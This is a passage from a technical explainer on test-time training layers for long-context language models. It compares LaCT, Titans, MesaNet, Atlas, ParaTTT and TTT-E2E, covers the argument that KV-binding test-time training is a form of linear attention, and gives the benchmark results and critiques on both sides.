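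The matrices $W_1$ and $W_3$ produce two versions of the input. The network applies SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function, to one of them, multiplies the two element by element, and uses $W_2$ to turn the result into the output. In a model with 3 billion parameters, each block has about 7.1 million fast weights, 18 times as many as in the DeltaNet model used for comparison.

The inner loss is $-f_W(k)\cdot v$, which rewards the memory for producing outputs that point in the same direction as the value. As in linear attention, this loss keeps pushing the weights even when the memory already returns the right value, so LaCT rescales the weights after each update to stop them from growing. (Later experiments cast doubt on whether memories of this kind store and retrieve values at all.)

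LaCT also changes the gradient with Muon, an optimizer developed for ordinary training. Any gradient matrix can be written as $USV^\top$, where $S$ holds the strength of the push in each of several perpendicular directions. Muon replaces it with approximately $UV^\top$, which makes all the strengths equal. If a chunk pushes the weights with a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon makes both steps the same size. In principle, this keeps a theme that spans thousands of tokens from drowning out a detail that appears once, but it also amplifies noise.

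Large chunks alone hurt performance on text. With a plain matrix as its memory, LaCT did worse than gated linear attention, a form of linear attention that fades old entries and updates after every token. It did better only after Zhang and colleagues added the larger nonlinear memory and Muon. They then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens and tested whether each could find a single fact planted in a long text. The table shows average percentage accuracy across three versions of this test, and training speed in tokens per second per GPU.

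| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with full attention | 99.5 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 4,100 |
| LaCT with Muon | 98.1 | 79.1 | 48.0 | 4,300 |
| DeltaNet with sliding-window attention | 96.9 | 48.6 | 28.4 | 5,100 |

At 4,000 tokens, the whole text fits into the attention window and the models score almost the same. Their scores differ at longer lengths, where LaCT and DeltaNet depend on their recurrent memories. LaCT's memory is clearly better than DeltaNet's, but it still misses about half the facts at 32,000 tokens. LaCT also trains only 5 per cent faster than the transformer, though this advantage should grow with longer texts because the computation needed for full attention increases faster than LaCT's.

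*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports a steeper decline for LaCT's published configuration in a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with a context of only 2,000 tokens. On the easiest version of the test, accuracy fell from 100 per cent at 2,000 tokens to 81.0 at 4,000, 37.4 at 8,000 and 3.0 at 16,000. A model with a fixed-size memory can process a text of any length, but the outer loop has prepared that memory only for the lengths used in training.

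Zhang and colleagues said they were releasing LaCT's code and weights, and several 2026 papers build on the design, including *Universal Test-Time Training*. Building on the design doesn't in itself repeat the original experiments, and the comparison at 1.3 billion parameters is closer to a check on the original language results.

### Images and video

Large chunks suit images better than text, because token order matters less in images. Zhang and colleagues tested LaCT on view synthesis, the task of rendering an object or scene from a new angle, given photographs of it and the camera positions. All the photographs form a single chunk, so LaCT updates the memory with one gradient step on as many as a million tokens.

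Given 48 photographs of an object, or about 197,000 tokens, LaCT processed the input in 1.4 seconds, while a model with full attention took 16.1 seconds. LaCT then rendered 38.7 new images per second, compared with 2.3 for the full-attention model. Its images were almost as accurate, scoring 39.1 decibels against 39.3 on a standard measure where higher is better. LaCT does much better at this task than at finding facts in text, probably because photographs of the same object overlap heavily. A memory can compress them without losing much, whereas a fact planted in a text appears only once.

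*Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) extends LaCT to scenes that change over time. It adds anchor weights, which give the fast weights a stable reference while they adapt to each chunk. Dynamic evaluation used a similar idea, pulling a model's weights back towards their original values.

Video creates even longer sequences. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) added TTT-MLP layers to CogVideo-X, a pre-trained video generator with 5 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to generate one-minute clips. Zhang and colleagues worked with shorter clips but a larger model, the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1. They replaced its self-attention layers with LaCT and sliding-window attention, then fine-tuned it to generate video a few frames at a time. The model's longest clips lasted 8.8 seconds and contained 56,160 tokens.

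In their video tests, LaCT's loss was similar to that of full attention and lower than that of Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba, with the same attention window. They warn that video generation has no reliable measure of quality, so the loss doesn't show whether viewers would notice a difference. The experiment shows that developers can add TTT layers to a large pre-trained transformer without retraining it from scratch.

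### Momentum, forgetting and "surprise"

Titans, a family of models from Google Research, keeps TTT-MLP's squared error but changes the step that follows from it. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, update the memory's weights $W$ as follows:

$$g_t = \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t\, g_t, \qquad W_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,W_{t-1} + S_t$$

Titans calls the gradient $g_t$ "surprise", because it tends to be large when the memory's prediction is far from the actual value. TTT layers already used this gradient, and Titans adds momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward in $S_t$, and forgetting, which shrinks the old weights by a fraction $\alpha_t$. The model computes $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ for each token. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.01 for 100 consecutive tokens, about 37 per cent of the old contents remain. A value close to 1 clears the memory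 almost completely, which could be useful when a text changes subject.

Behrouz and colleagues argue that gradients can become very small after a surprising event, so the memory may miss what comes next, and that momentum prevents this. The formula only partly supports their argument. If $\eta_t$ is 0.9, a surprising token changes the weights again at 90 per cent of the original strength, then at 81 per cent, and so on. This reinforces what the memory learned from that token, but the content of later tokens enters the memory only through their own gradients.

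Whatever the explanation, both additions help. Behrouz and colleagues removed one component at a time from the memory module and measured the effect on perplexity and on accuracy in a long-context test:

| Version | Perplexity | Long-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete memory module | 27.01 | 92.68 |
| Without forgetting | 29.04 | 85.60 |
| Without momentum | 28.98 | 87.12 |
| Without short convolutions | 28.73 | 90.28 |
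| With a matrix instead of a deeper network | 28.49 | 85.34 |

The convolutions lowered perplexity more than the deeper memory did, but the deeper memory made a larger difference in the long-context test, where the model had more to remember.

Most Titans models combine this memory with attention. One version retrieves information from the memory and adds it to the current segment of text as extra tokens, so that attention can weight it by relevance. Another runs the memory and sliding-window attention side by side and combines their outputs through a gate. With 760 million parameters and 30 billion training tokens, the gated version reached a perplexity of 18.61 on Wikipedia text. A hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet (DeltaNet with forgetting, now used in several released models) reached 19.88, and a transformer reached 25.21.

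The transformer's score is surprisingly poor and may make Titans look better than it is. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *MesaNet* that the Titans experiments used one learning rate for every model, which can favour some designs over others. In their own experiments, they tuned the learning rate separately for each model and trained all the models on the same data in the same order. At 1 billion parameters, most of the recurrent models had a higher average perplexity than the transformer, and their new recurrent model roughly matched it.

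They also found that many popular benchmarks barely test memory. A model whose attention layers covered only four tokens at a time averaged 49.6 per cent on eight common-sense tests, while the full transformer averaged 51.6. Six of the eight accuracy tests in the main Titans comparison are among them, so higher scores on those six are weak evidence of better long-term memory.

Behrouz and colleagues wrote that they intended to release their code soon. Later in 2025, *Titans Revisited* still reported that the lack of code and several unclear design choices made the results hard to reproduce, and it presented a new implementation.

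### Fitting the whole context at once

A gradient step improves the memory without finding the best weights. In the earlier example with the keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the delta rule missed the matrix that fits both entries. Von Oswald and colleagues' Mesa layer calculates the best-fitting matrix for all the tokens so far, with less weight on older ones. It doesn't need to keep the tokens, because everything relevant to the squared error fits into two running sums:

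$$M_t = \gamma_t M_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad C_t = \gamma_t C_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$$

$$z_t = M_t\,(C_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t$$

$M_t$ is the memory from gated linear attention, and $C_t$ records how the keys overlap. $\gamma_t$ controls forgetting, $\beta_t$ controls the strength of new entries, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. In the example, without forgetting or the correction, the layer turns the query $(1, 0)$ into $(1, -0.75)$. This is perpendicular to $k_2$, so $v_2$ contributes nothing and the memory returns exactly $v_1$.

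Calculating the inverse directly would be slow, so the layer uses conjugate gradient, a method that approaches the solution step by step. The main experiments used 30 steps per token, but stopping once the answer was accurate enough gave the same performance with about 9 steps on average. The layer still needs several times as much arithmetic as gated linear attention, which von Oswald and colleagues consider its biggest shortcoming.

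In a comparison of models with 1 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, MesaNet averaged 41.8 per cent accuracy on six tests of recall from the prompt, Gated DeltaNet 39.5 and the transformer 52.3. Sliding-window attention over 1,024 tokens reached 40.8, almost as high as MesaNet. Since the Mesa layer already gets close to the best possible fit, a better optimizer for the same objective is unlikely to close the gap with the transformer. The memory, a single matrix per attention head, may be too small, or the squared error may be the wrong objective.

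In *ATLAS*, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025) try to overcome both the small memory and the limits of single-token updates. Their model, Atlas, uses a deeper network as its memory, updates that memory to fit a window of recent tokens instead of only the latest one, and modifies the gradient with Muon. It also expands each key into a longer vector of products of its entries, so that different keys can overlap less. With products of two entries, for example, the overlap between $k_1$ and $k_2$ can fall from 0.6 to $0.6^2 = 0.36$, which reduces interference between the values stored under them.

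On BABILong, a test of reasoning about facts scattered through very long documents, Behrouz and colleagues report that Atlas improved on Titans and reached more than 80 per cent accuracy with 10 million tokens. The paper's comparisons with other models need more caution. Von Oswald and colleagues note that it took baseline results from earlier work that used a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty per token, so scores from different tokenizers aren't directly comparable.

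Behrouz and colleagues prefer the term "test time memorization" to "test-time training" for such models, because skills typically don't carry over to a new context once the memory is cleared.

### Memories that change at different speeds

A standard transformer stores information in its KV cache, which changes with every token, and in its weights, which don't change after release. *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes memories that update at a range of speeds between these two. It describes a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own stream of information and update frequency. On this view, an optimizer is also a kind of memory, because its momentum compresses the gradients it has processed.

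"Nested Learning" proposes a "continuum memory system", which replaces the division into short-term and long-term memory with a spectrum of blocks that update at different rates. For example, one block might update after every few dozen tokens, another after several thousand, and a third only rarely. The fastest block could store information about the current paragraph, while the slowest kept information that remained useful across documents. The paper's architecture, Hope, combines this system with a version of Titans that modifies its own learning process.

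*Nested Learning* reports that Hope improves continual learning and long-context reasoning while remaining competitive as a general language model. The continual learning result is more relevant to the debate about powerful AI than the claims for LaCT or Titans, because it concerns keeping knowledge over time. But the paper also describes catastrophic forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to store new information. Using several update speeds can help control what a model keeps, but it can't remove that limit.

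### Small updates without the wait

LaCT gains speed by letting thousands of tokens share starting weights, so no token benefits from what the memory learned from earlier tokens in the same chunk. In *ParaTTT*, Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) try to keep an update for every token and still calculate the updates in parallel. Earlier methods could do this only for linear memories such as DeltaNet's.

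ParaTTT first guesses the gradients inside the network for every token. Treating these gradients as known makes the remaining calculation linear, so existing methods for Gated DeltaNet and similar layers can handle it in parallel. ParaTTT calculates the weights that would result, uses them to calculate better gradients, and repeats the process. If the gradients stop changing, they are the same as those from the exact token-by-token calculation.

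With a context of 4,000 tokens, two rounds were as accurate as TTT-MLP's approximation and made the inner loop 32 times faster. A complete model with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times faster. Loo and colleagues' proof that the guesses converge covers only a two-layer variant under certain conditions, so the evidence that the method is reliable for deeper memories is experimental. The speed-up applies to training and reading a prompt, but not to generating text, because the model still updates its memory one token at a time as it writes.

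The main designs now differ in almost every part of the update:

| Design | Inner objective | Optimizer | Tokens per update | State | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-MLP | Squared error | Gradient descent | 16 for text | Two-layer network | 1.3 billion for text; 5 billion for video |
| Titans | Squared error | Gradient descent with momentum and forgetting | Adjustable | Network with one or more layers, plus momentum | 760 million |
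| LaCT | Dot product | Muon, then rescaling | 2,048 or 4,096 for text; up to 1 million for images | SwiGLU network, up to 40% of the model's weights | 3 billion for text; 14 billion for video |
| MesaNet | Squared error over all tokens so far | Conjugate gradient | 1 | Two matrices per head | 1 billion |
| ParaTTT | Squared error | Gradient descent with forgetting | 1, approximated in parallel during training | Two-layer network | 1.3 billion |

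At 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, ParaTTT had lower perplexity than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 and was better at extracting facts from web pages and PDFs. Loo and colleagues describe its perplexity as competitive with that of same-size transformers. Their results suggest that the nonlinear memory proposed in 2024 can be useful without being as slow as it first appeared.

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* provides separate evidence that individual tokens matter. Its model processes text in chunks but gives each token its own momentum and forgetting factors. Replacing these with one value per chunk reduced accuracy at finding a planted fact in 8,000 tokens from 95.4 to 6.8 per cent, about the same as with sliding-window attention alone. Behrouz and colleagues had suggested the same simplification to train larger Titans models faster.

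## The result that a common form of test-time training reduces to linear attention

Designers of TTT layers have mostly tried to make the inner memory better at returning each value from its key. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (released February 2026, presented at ICML 2026), Liu, Elflein and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that this effort rests on a mistake. In their view, the inner loop of a layer trained by KV binding is an elaborate way of computing linear attention, the recurrent layer that keeps a running sum, and doesn't memorise a text and look things up in it.

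### Four results that are odd for a memory

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on two systems with public code. The first, LaCT, updates its memory once per large chunk. They trained it as a language model with 760 million parameters and as a view-synthesis model with 114 million. The second, ViTTT, is an image classifier with 90 million parameters that uses TTT layers.

The researchers first ran extra inner-loop training steps on trained models at inference. The inner loss fell, meaning the memory fitted its keys and values better, but the language model's predictions and the rendered images got steadily worse.

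Liu and colleagues then compared queries with keys. The inner loop trains the memory on keys, but the layer reads it with queries, so the two should be similar. They plotted both from a trained LaCT view-synthesis model using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together, and found a clear mismatch across layers. The memory therefore receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and they argue that it can't be expected to retrieve stored values reliably.

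Two further experiments changed the layer itself. In one, the layer read its memory with the key instead of the query. In the other, the inner loop used gradient ascent, which raises the inner loss instead of lowering it. Liu and colleagues retrained the ascent models from scratch, so the rest of the network could adapt.

| Version | Text perplexity (LaCT) | View synthesis, decibels (LaCT) | Image accuracy, % (ViTTT) |
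|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |

Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the other two measures. Surprisingly, no result got much worse. The small improvements may be due to chance, because the paper doesn't estimate how much results vary between training runs.

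### Rewriting gradient steps as a sum

The explanation starts from a memory whose last layer is a plain matrix $W$ with no added constant:

$$f(x) = \phi(x; \Theta)\,W$$

Here $\phi$ stands for all the earlier layers, $\Theta$ for their weights, and $\phi(x;\Theta)$ for the features they compute from an input. Vectors are rows in this section, so matrices stand to their right. When a token arrives with key $k$, the memory predicts $f_t(k) = \phi_t(k)W_t$, where $\phi_t$ means $\phi$ with its current weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for $W_t$ is the features multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the output:

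$$\nabla_{W_t} \ell = \phi_t(k)^\top \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_t(k)}$$

One step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives

$$W_{t+1} = W_t + \phi_t(k)^\top g_t(k), \qquad g_t(k) = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_t(k)}$$

The same step also changes $\Theta$, which turns $\phi_t$ into $\phi_{t+1}$. Applying the updated memory to a query $q$ gives the output

$$o = \phi_{t+1}(q)\,\big(W_t + \phi_t(k)^\top g_t(k)\big)$$

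A linear attention layer that starts from a matrix $S_0$ and reads one token outputs $q\,(S_0 + k^\top v)$. The two formulas match if $\phi_{t+1}(q)$ is the query, $\phi_t(k)$ the key and $g_t(k)$ the value. Over a whole text, each token adds one term:

$$o_t = \phi_{t+1}(q_t)\Big(W_0 + \sum_{i \le t} \phi_i(k_i)^\top g_i(k_i)\Big)$$

The reduction also holds with momentum, because momentum only changes the weight of each term. With a constant momentum factor of 0.9, the newest token has a weight of 1, the one before it 1.9 and the one before that 2.71.

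The form of $g$ depends on the inner loss. LaCT and ViTTT both use the dot product $-f(k)\cdot v$, whose slope is $-v$, so $g = \eta v$, the ordinary value multiplied by the step size. Gradient ascent changes $g$ to $-\eta v$. But the value is the product of the token's vector and a matrix that the outer loop trains. If the outer loop learns that matrix with the opposite sign, the minus signs cancel and the layer computes exactly what it did with gradient descent.

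Liu and colleagues explain the other results in a similar way. Running extra inner steps at inference changes the effective queries, keys and values, so the rest of the network receives inputs it wasn't trained on. Queries and keys needn't resemble each other, because the layer only uses them to compute the effective ones. A key used as a query still goes through $\phi_{t+1}$ instead of $\phi_t$, so the effective query and key still differ.

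### Removing one component at a time

If LaCT's inner loop is linear attention with additions, removing the additions should do little harm to its performance. Liu and colleagues removed them in six cumulative steps. Speed is in millions of tokens processed per second by the language model's TTT layer, first with sequential updates and then with parallel updates.

| Version | Text perplexity | View synthesis (dB) | Image accuracy (%) | Speed in sequence | Speed in parallel |
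|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 | 4.30 | – |
| Update only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 | 10.60 | – |
| Stop rescaling the weights | 16.31 | 25.93 | 79.63 | 11.02 | 30.18 |
| Use one matrix as the memory | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39 | 12.95 | 49.69 |
| Use one step size for all tokens | 16.12 | 25.70 | 79.39 | 13.31 | 53.99 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 | 79.39 | 14.40 | 57.28 |
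| Remove Muon (plain linear attention) | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 | 89.67 | 124.6 |

(Some steps don't apply to every system. ViTTT never used Muon, for example, so its last step removed a different way of normalising the gradient.)

Updating only the last layer gave the best result on all three tasks. For text, a single matrix without momentum did almost as well, with a perplexity of 15.97, so the nonlinear memory and several of the optimizer's refinements contributed little. But removing Muon raised perplexity by 0.83. View synthesis lost 0.22 decibels without the deeper memory and lost nothing without Muon.

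The paper gives two figures for how much the simplification worsens results on text overall. The introduction gives 0.87, which is the gap from the best variant ($16.80 - 15.93$). The results section gives about 0.4, which is the gap from the original LaCT ($16.80 - 16.43 = 0.37$). The introduction describes 0.87 as the advantage of the full TTT model, but that advantage is 0.37. The 0.87 figure, or about 5 per cent, is the relevant one for a designer who wants to know what the best TTT layer adds to linear attention.

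When only the last matrix changes and nothing rescales it, the memory is a running sum, so a chip can add up different parts of it at the same time. This parallel calculation made the layer up to 4 times as fast as the same variant run in sequence. Plain linear attention run in parallel was 29 times as fast as the original layer. A complete model gains far less because the TTT layer is only part of its computation. The parallel version of LaCT without rescaling trained 1.19 times as fast as the original.

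### Where the general formula stops being linear attention

In ordinary linear attention, what a token adds to the sum doesn't depend on what the memory already contains. In the general formula, $\phi_i$ depends on every update before token $i$, because those updates changed $\Theta$. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. When the earlier layers also learn, each feature depends nonlinearly on previous features, which depend on still earlier ones, so the output is no longer a simple weighted sum over the text. The exact reduction therefore applies only to the simplified versions, while the original LaCT updates all three of its matrices. Loo and colleagues' ParaTTT has to estimate its inner gradients and then refine them because of the same dependence on earlier updates.

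With a squared-error loss, the effective values depend on the memory too. The delta rule's memory fits the formula because it is a sum of keys times values, but the layer has to read from the memory before it can calculate each value. A definition of linear attention broad enough to include DeltaNet ignores this dependence, which is the main difference between DeltaNet and ordinary linear attention.

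The derivation also applies to training done before the model is used. When a network's last layer is a plain matrix trained by ordinary gradient descent, the final matrix equals the starting matrix plus a sum of features times error signals. This is true of a pre-trained language model, which everyone would agree has memorised something. The formula describes how the weights changed, but it doesn't determine what information they now hold.

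Muon creates a narrower problem for the derivation of LaCT. LaCT applies Muon to a gradient that already includes momentum from earlier steps, but Liu and colleagues rewrite the result as a sum of terms that Muon has processed separately. The two results generally differ. If two gradients have the same single direction and equal strength, Muon gives their sum a strength of 1, but processing them separately and then adding gives 2. The general theorem doesn't involve Muon, so the problem affects only the claim that the full LaCT update can be written as linear attention.

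### Whether the layers memorise

Linear attention is itself a kind of memory. *Double-Take* (2026), which studies memory in long texts, and *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) both describe it that way. A layer that is equivalent to linear attention can therefore still be a memory. The result's substantive claim is that these layers don't depend on fitting keys to values accurately.

The gradient-ascent result is weak evidence for that claim. In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) proves that for dot-product losses, under conditions similar to those of the theorem, every ascent model has a descent counterpart with identical outputs. The counterpart starts with the last matrix negated and negates the memory's output when the network reads it. A memory that holds $-v$ under $k$ contains the same information as one that holds $v$, since the next layer can change the sign. Equal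 scores after retraining are therefore compatible with a working memory. Hu also found that ViTTT's code reverses the gradients in only one of its two trainable parts, while the other, a small convolution, still learns by descent.

Squared error has no such symmetry. If a descent step reduces the error for a key to 90 per cent of its previous size, an equal ascent step increases it to 110 per cent. Hu trained a small classifier with a squared-error memory to classify a new example after being given 12 labelled ones. Across three runs, accuracy averaged 79.5 per cent with descent. With ascent, the model still learned the task, but accuracy averaged 70.4 per cent. One small experiment can't establish how large language models would behave.

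Hu also changed the inner loop of two released TTT-Linear models without retraining them and measured perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*:

| Inner loop | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Memory's prediction removed from the update | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| The same, with the original size of each token's gradient restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
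| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Gradient ascent | 2,596 | 1,530 |

Without inner-loop updates, perplexity was more than four times as high, so these models rely heavily on what the inner loop writes. They rely much less on subtracting what the memory already predicts, which is the delta rule's advantage over linear attention. Removing this subtraction raised perplexity by only about 3 per cent. One reason is that TTT-Linear normalises the prediction before comparing it with the target, which almost completely cancels the prediction's contribution to the gradient at the start of training. In trained models, that contribution is on average about a quarter of the size of the whole gradient.

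These measurements partly support both sides. The updates carry information that the models need, as one would expect of a memory, but most of their value for predicting this text doesn't come from explicit error correction. Even after Hu removed the prediction, the update depended on the memory through the normalisation, so the remainder isn't pure linear attention. Hu also reset the memory every 2,048 tokens and didn't test whether a model could replace an outdated fact with a new one, which is where error correction should matter most.

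A memory could also produce the other anomalies that Liu and colleagues report. The outer loop prepares the network for a particular number of inner steps, so a memory trained for one step could easily do worse after several, however well it then fitted the keys. Reading the memory with keys instead of queries can work if related tokens have similar keys. In full attention, a token would then mostly retrieve its own value, but LaCT's language model reads its memory before it writes the current chunk, so that value isn't there yet. The language model also uses sliding-window attention for nearby text, and Liu and colleagues measured its performance only by average perplexity, which can hide weak recall, as it did for DeltaNet. Testing whether the model can retrieve a fact planted far back in a text would show more directly whether replacing queries with keys harms recall.

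### What the designers of these layers have found since

Liu and colleagues thank Tianyuan Zhang, LaCT's first author, for experimental details, and Yu Sun, who led the work on TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP, for reading an early version. That doesn't mean either of them accepts the paper's conclusion.

The closest thing to a reply is *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the ViTTT group. It cites the result as complementing findings that deeper memories can do worse than shallow ones. It describes the result as an analysis of "connections" between TTT and linear attention, which is milder than the original claim, and still tries to build better memories.

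Their first experiment seems to support Liu and colleagues. They trained two language models based on LaCT, each with about 0.5 billion parameters, on 92.5 billion tokens. One calculated each gradient from the current memory, as usual. The other calculated every gradient from the starting weights, so no update depended on earlier ones. With a linear memory that starts at zero, this second method is linear attention. The model that used it found 37.9 per cent of single facts planted in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 28.3 per cent for the usual method. But the whole advantage came from the easiest of three versions of the test. On the two harder versions, the usual method was ahead by 28.1 to 15.8 per cent and by 11.8 to 7.0 per cent.

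Li and colleagues suspect that nonlinear memories are hard to train in one pass. They took keys and values from a transformer and fitted a single matrix and a two-layer network to them. The matrix could reach a lower error than the network after one pass, but the network overtook it by the sixteenth pass if the updates were small. This could also explain why updating only the last layer worked so well for LaCT. A larger memory may be useful in principle, but a single pass over a text doesn't train it properly.

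DeltaTTT therefore trains the two layers separately. The first learns to predict the value from the key, and the second learns to predict the same value from the first layer's output. Each uses the delta rule, so training can still run in parallel. On the same LaCT-based design, DeltaTTT retrieved 50.5 per cent of the planted facts, and switching off the second layer's updates reduced this to 36.0 per cent. In a check on one text of 32,000 tokens, updates during reading cut the memory's error by 82 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for DeltaNet.

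The models with better fit also had better recall, as the memory view predicts. This doesn't prove that view, because the models differ in other ways and each was measured on its own keys and values. A transformer with full attention still did far better than any of them, at 72.4 per cent.

Other researchers continue to build on the memory view. *Titan-Llama* (2026) replaces the long-range attention of a pre-trained model with a memory trained by KV binding. It treats the updated weights as a memory but lists how the model retrieves information from them as a question for future work.

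### What this means for calling TTT layers a new architecture

Even given Liu and colleagues' result, a network that uses TTT layers instead of full attention still has a different architecture from a standard transformer, because linear attention isn't full attention. But the result makes the difference less novel. TTT layers belong to the same family as linear attention and DeltaNet, and deriving their update rule from gradient descent doesn't by itself give them an ability that those layers lack. Liu and colleagues describe them as linear attention "with enhanced representational capacity". Measuring how much the extra capacity helps requires comparisons with well-tuned members of the family, and for LaCT's predictions of text it lowered perplexity by less than 1 point.

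The evidence is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Liu and colleagues tested only LaCT and ViTTT, both with dot-product losses. They expect the result to extend to Titans and Atlas, which meet the theorem's conditions, but couldn't test them because there was no public code. TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP normalise the memory's output, so they don't fit the conditions exactly.

Liu and colleagues also exclude methods that don't use KV binding. Ouyang and colleagues' method, for example, updates only the last matrix of an MLP block, as LaCT's best variant does. But it trains that matrix towards the model's internal state at the next position instead of the current token's value. TTT-E2E uses the whole network's next-token loss in the inner loop. If a lower inner loss means better prediction of the text, the case against KV binding doesn't necessarily apply.

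## TTT-E2E: training a transformer on its own context

In December 2025, Tandon and colleagues introduced TTT-E2E (end-to-end test-time training), which drops KV binding. It continues to train a transformer with sliding-window attention on next-token prediction, the usual loss for language models, as the model processes its context. Yu Sun, who had led the earlier work on TTT layers, also led this project.

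### A transformer without attention

Tandon and colleagues introduce the method with a deliberately weakened model, a transformer without attention layers. No information passes between positions, so it is a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one immediately before it. After "Ottoline" it can predict only what usually follows that name in its training data, even if the text gave the surname a line earlier.

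This model stores context in its MLP weights by taking gradient steps on the text it processes. Suppose it has received $x_1$ and $x_2$ and has to predict $x_3$. It first predicts $x_2$ from $x_1$, compares the prediction with the real $x_2$, and takes a gradient step on the loss. The updated MLP weights now contain some information about $x_1$ and what followed it, and the model uses them to predict $x_3$ from $x_2$. In a longer text this happens at every position, so after "Ottoline Brandreth" appears once, the model gives "Brandreth" a higher probability the next time "Ottoline" appears.

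The researchers tested small two-block models on texts of 128 tokens. A model trained in the ordinary way did only slightly better than the bigram model when it took gradient steps at test time. When the outer loop had trained the starting weights for those steps, the model did almost as well as a transformer with full attention, and its loss kept falling over the course of the text.

Dynamic evaluation also takes gradient steps after ordinary training, but it gained much more in Krause and colleagues' experiments, probably because their model had more text to learn from. It kept learning across a whole collection of articles, while the toy model has only 128 tokens.

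### Why the outer loop needs gradients of gradients

Take the simplest case, with one update between the first prediction and the second. The loss after learning is $\ell_2(W_1)$, where $W_1 = W_0 - \eta\nabla\ell_1(W_0)$. To improve the starting weights, the outer loop has to know how this loss depends on $W_0$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{W_0}\,\ell_2(W_1) = \big(I - \eta\,\nabla^2\ell_1(W_0)\big)\,\nabla\ell_2(W_1)$$

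The matrix $\nabla^2\ell_1$ contains second derivatives, the gradient of the gradient. It appears because changing the starting weights also changes the step the inner loop takes from them.

A made-up model with a single weight $w$ shows how much this can matter. Half of all documents have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and the other half have $2(w-1)^2$. The model takes one gradient step on each document, with a learning rate of 0.2. That step covers 20 per cent of the distance to the best weight on the first kind of document and 80 per cent on the second, where the loss is steeper.

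| Starting weight | Average loss before the step | Average loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (best for a frozen model) | 0.20 | 0.104 |
| 0.2 (best for a model that learns) | 0.65 | 0.032 |

The better starting point for learning looks three times worse to anyone who tests the frozen model. It lies close to the documents that the inner loop learns slowly and leaves the others to the update. Ordinary training would never choose it. (TTT-E2E can't neglect the opening of a text in this way, because its outer loss averages over all positions, including those before the first update.)

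### From the toy to a working model

Updating after every token is not only slow but also unstable, because a single odd token can produce an enormous gradient. TTT-E2E therefore takes one step per batch of $b$ tokens, using their average gradient:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{t=(i-1)b+1}^{ib} \nabla\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

In the toy model with batches of 16, the loss rises towards the end of each batch, because the weights don't yet reflect the latest tokens. Like LaCT, TTT-E2E makes these tokens available through a sliding window at least as long as a batch. The main experiments use a window of 8,000 tokens and batches of 1,000, so a text of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates.

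The inner loop changes only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. When it also changed attention, normalisation or embedding layers, the outer loop became unstable. Each updated block gets a second MLP that stays frozen to preserve knowledge from pre-training, and the researchers made all the MLPs narrower to keep the parameter count the same. A model with 24 blocks fell behind full attention as the context grew when the inner loop updated only the last one or three blocks. It kept up when the inner loop updated the last six, and updating twelve brought little further improvement.

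In that 760-million-parameter model, the changing weights total 88 million numbers. Full attention would store two vectors of 1,536 numbers per token in each of the 24 blocks, so its cache would reach the same size after only about 1,200 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the cache would be over 100 times as large as the changing weights.

When the model generates text, it trains on its own output each time that output fills a batch. Tandon and colleagues gave their models 8,000 tokens from a book, had them generate 8,000 more, and used another model, Qwen3-8B, to measure how predictable the result was. Qwen3-8B's loss was lower on the text from TTT-E2E than on the text from full attention, which means the TTT-E2E text was more predictable. The researchers also looked at about 20 samples and thought they were reasonable. This is weak evidence of quality, since predictable prose isn't necessarily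 good. The models also hadn't gone through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and long outputs usually become important after those stages.

### Loss at 128,000 tokens

The largest models have 3 billion parameters and were trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues first trained each design on web text with 8,000 tokens of context. They then fine-tuned separate copies on books for each context length, up to 128,000 tokens.

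Without updates, the sliding-window transformer fell further behind full attention as the context grew. Its loss at 128,000 tokens was the highest of all the designs, but updates made it the lowest. TTT-E2E kept about the same lead over full attention at every length, while Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and LaCT, all combined with the same window, did worse relative to full attention as the context grew. Beyond 32,000 tokens, the loss of these three designs also rose in absolute terms. A training batch holds fewer separate texts when each text is longer, which makes the gradients noisier, and the three designs gained too little from the extra context to offset this.

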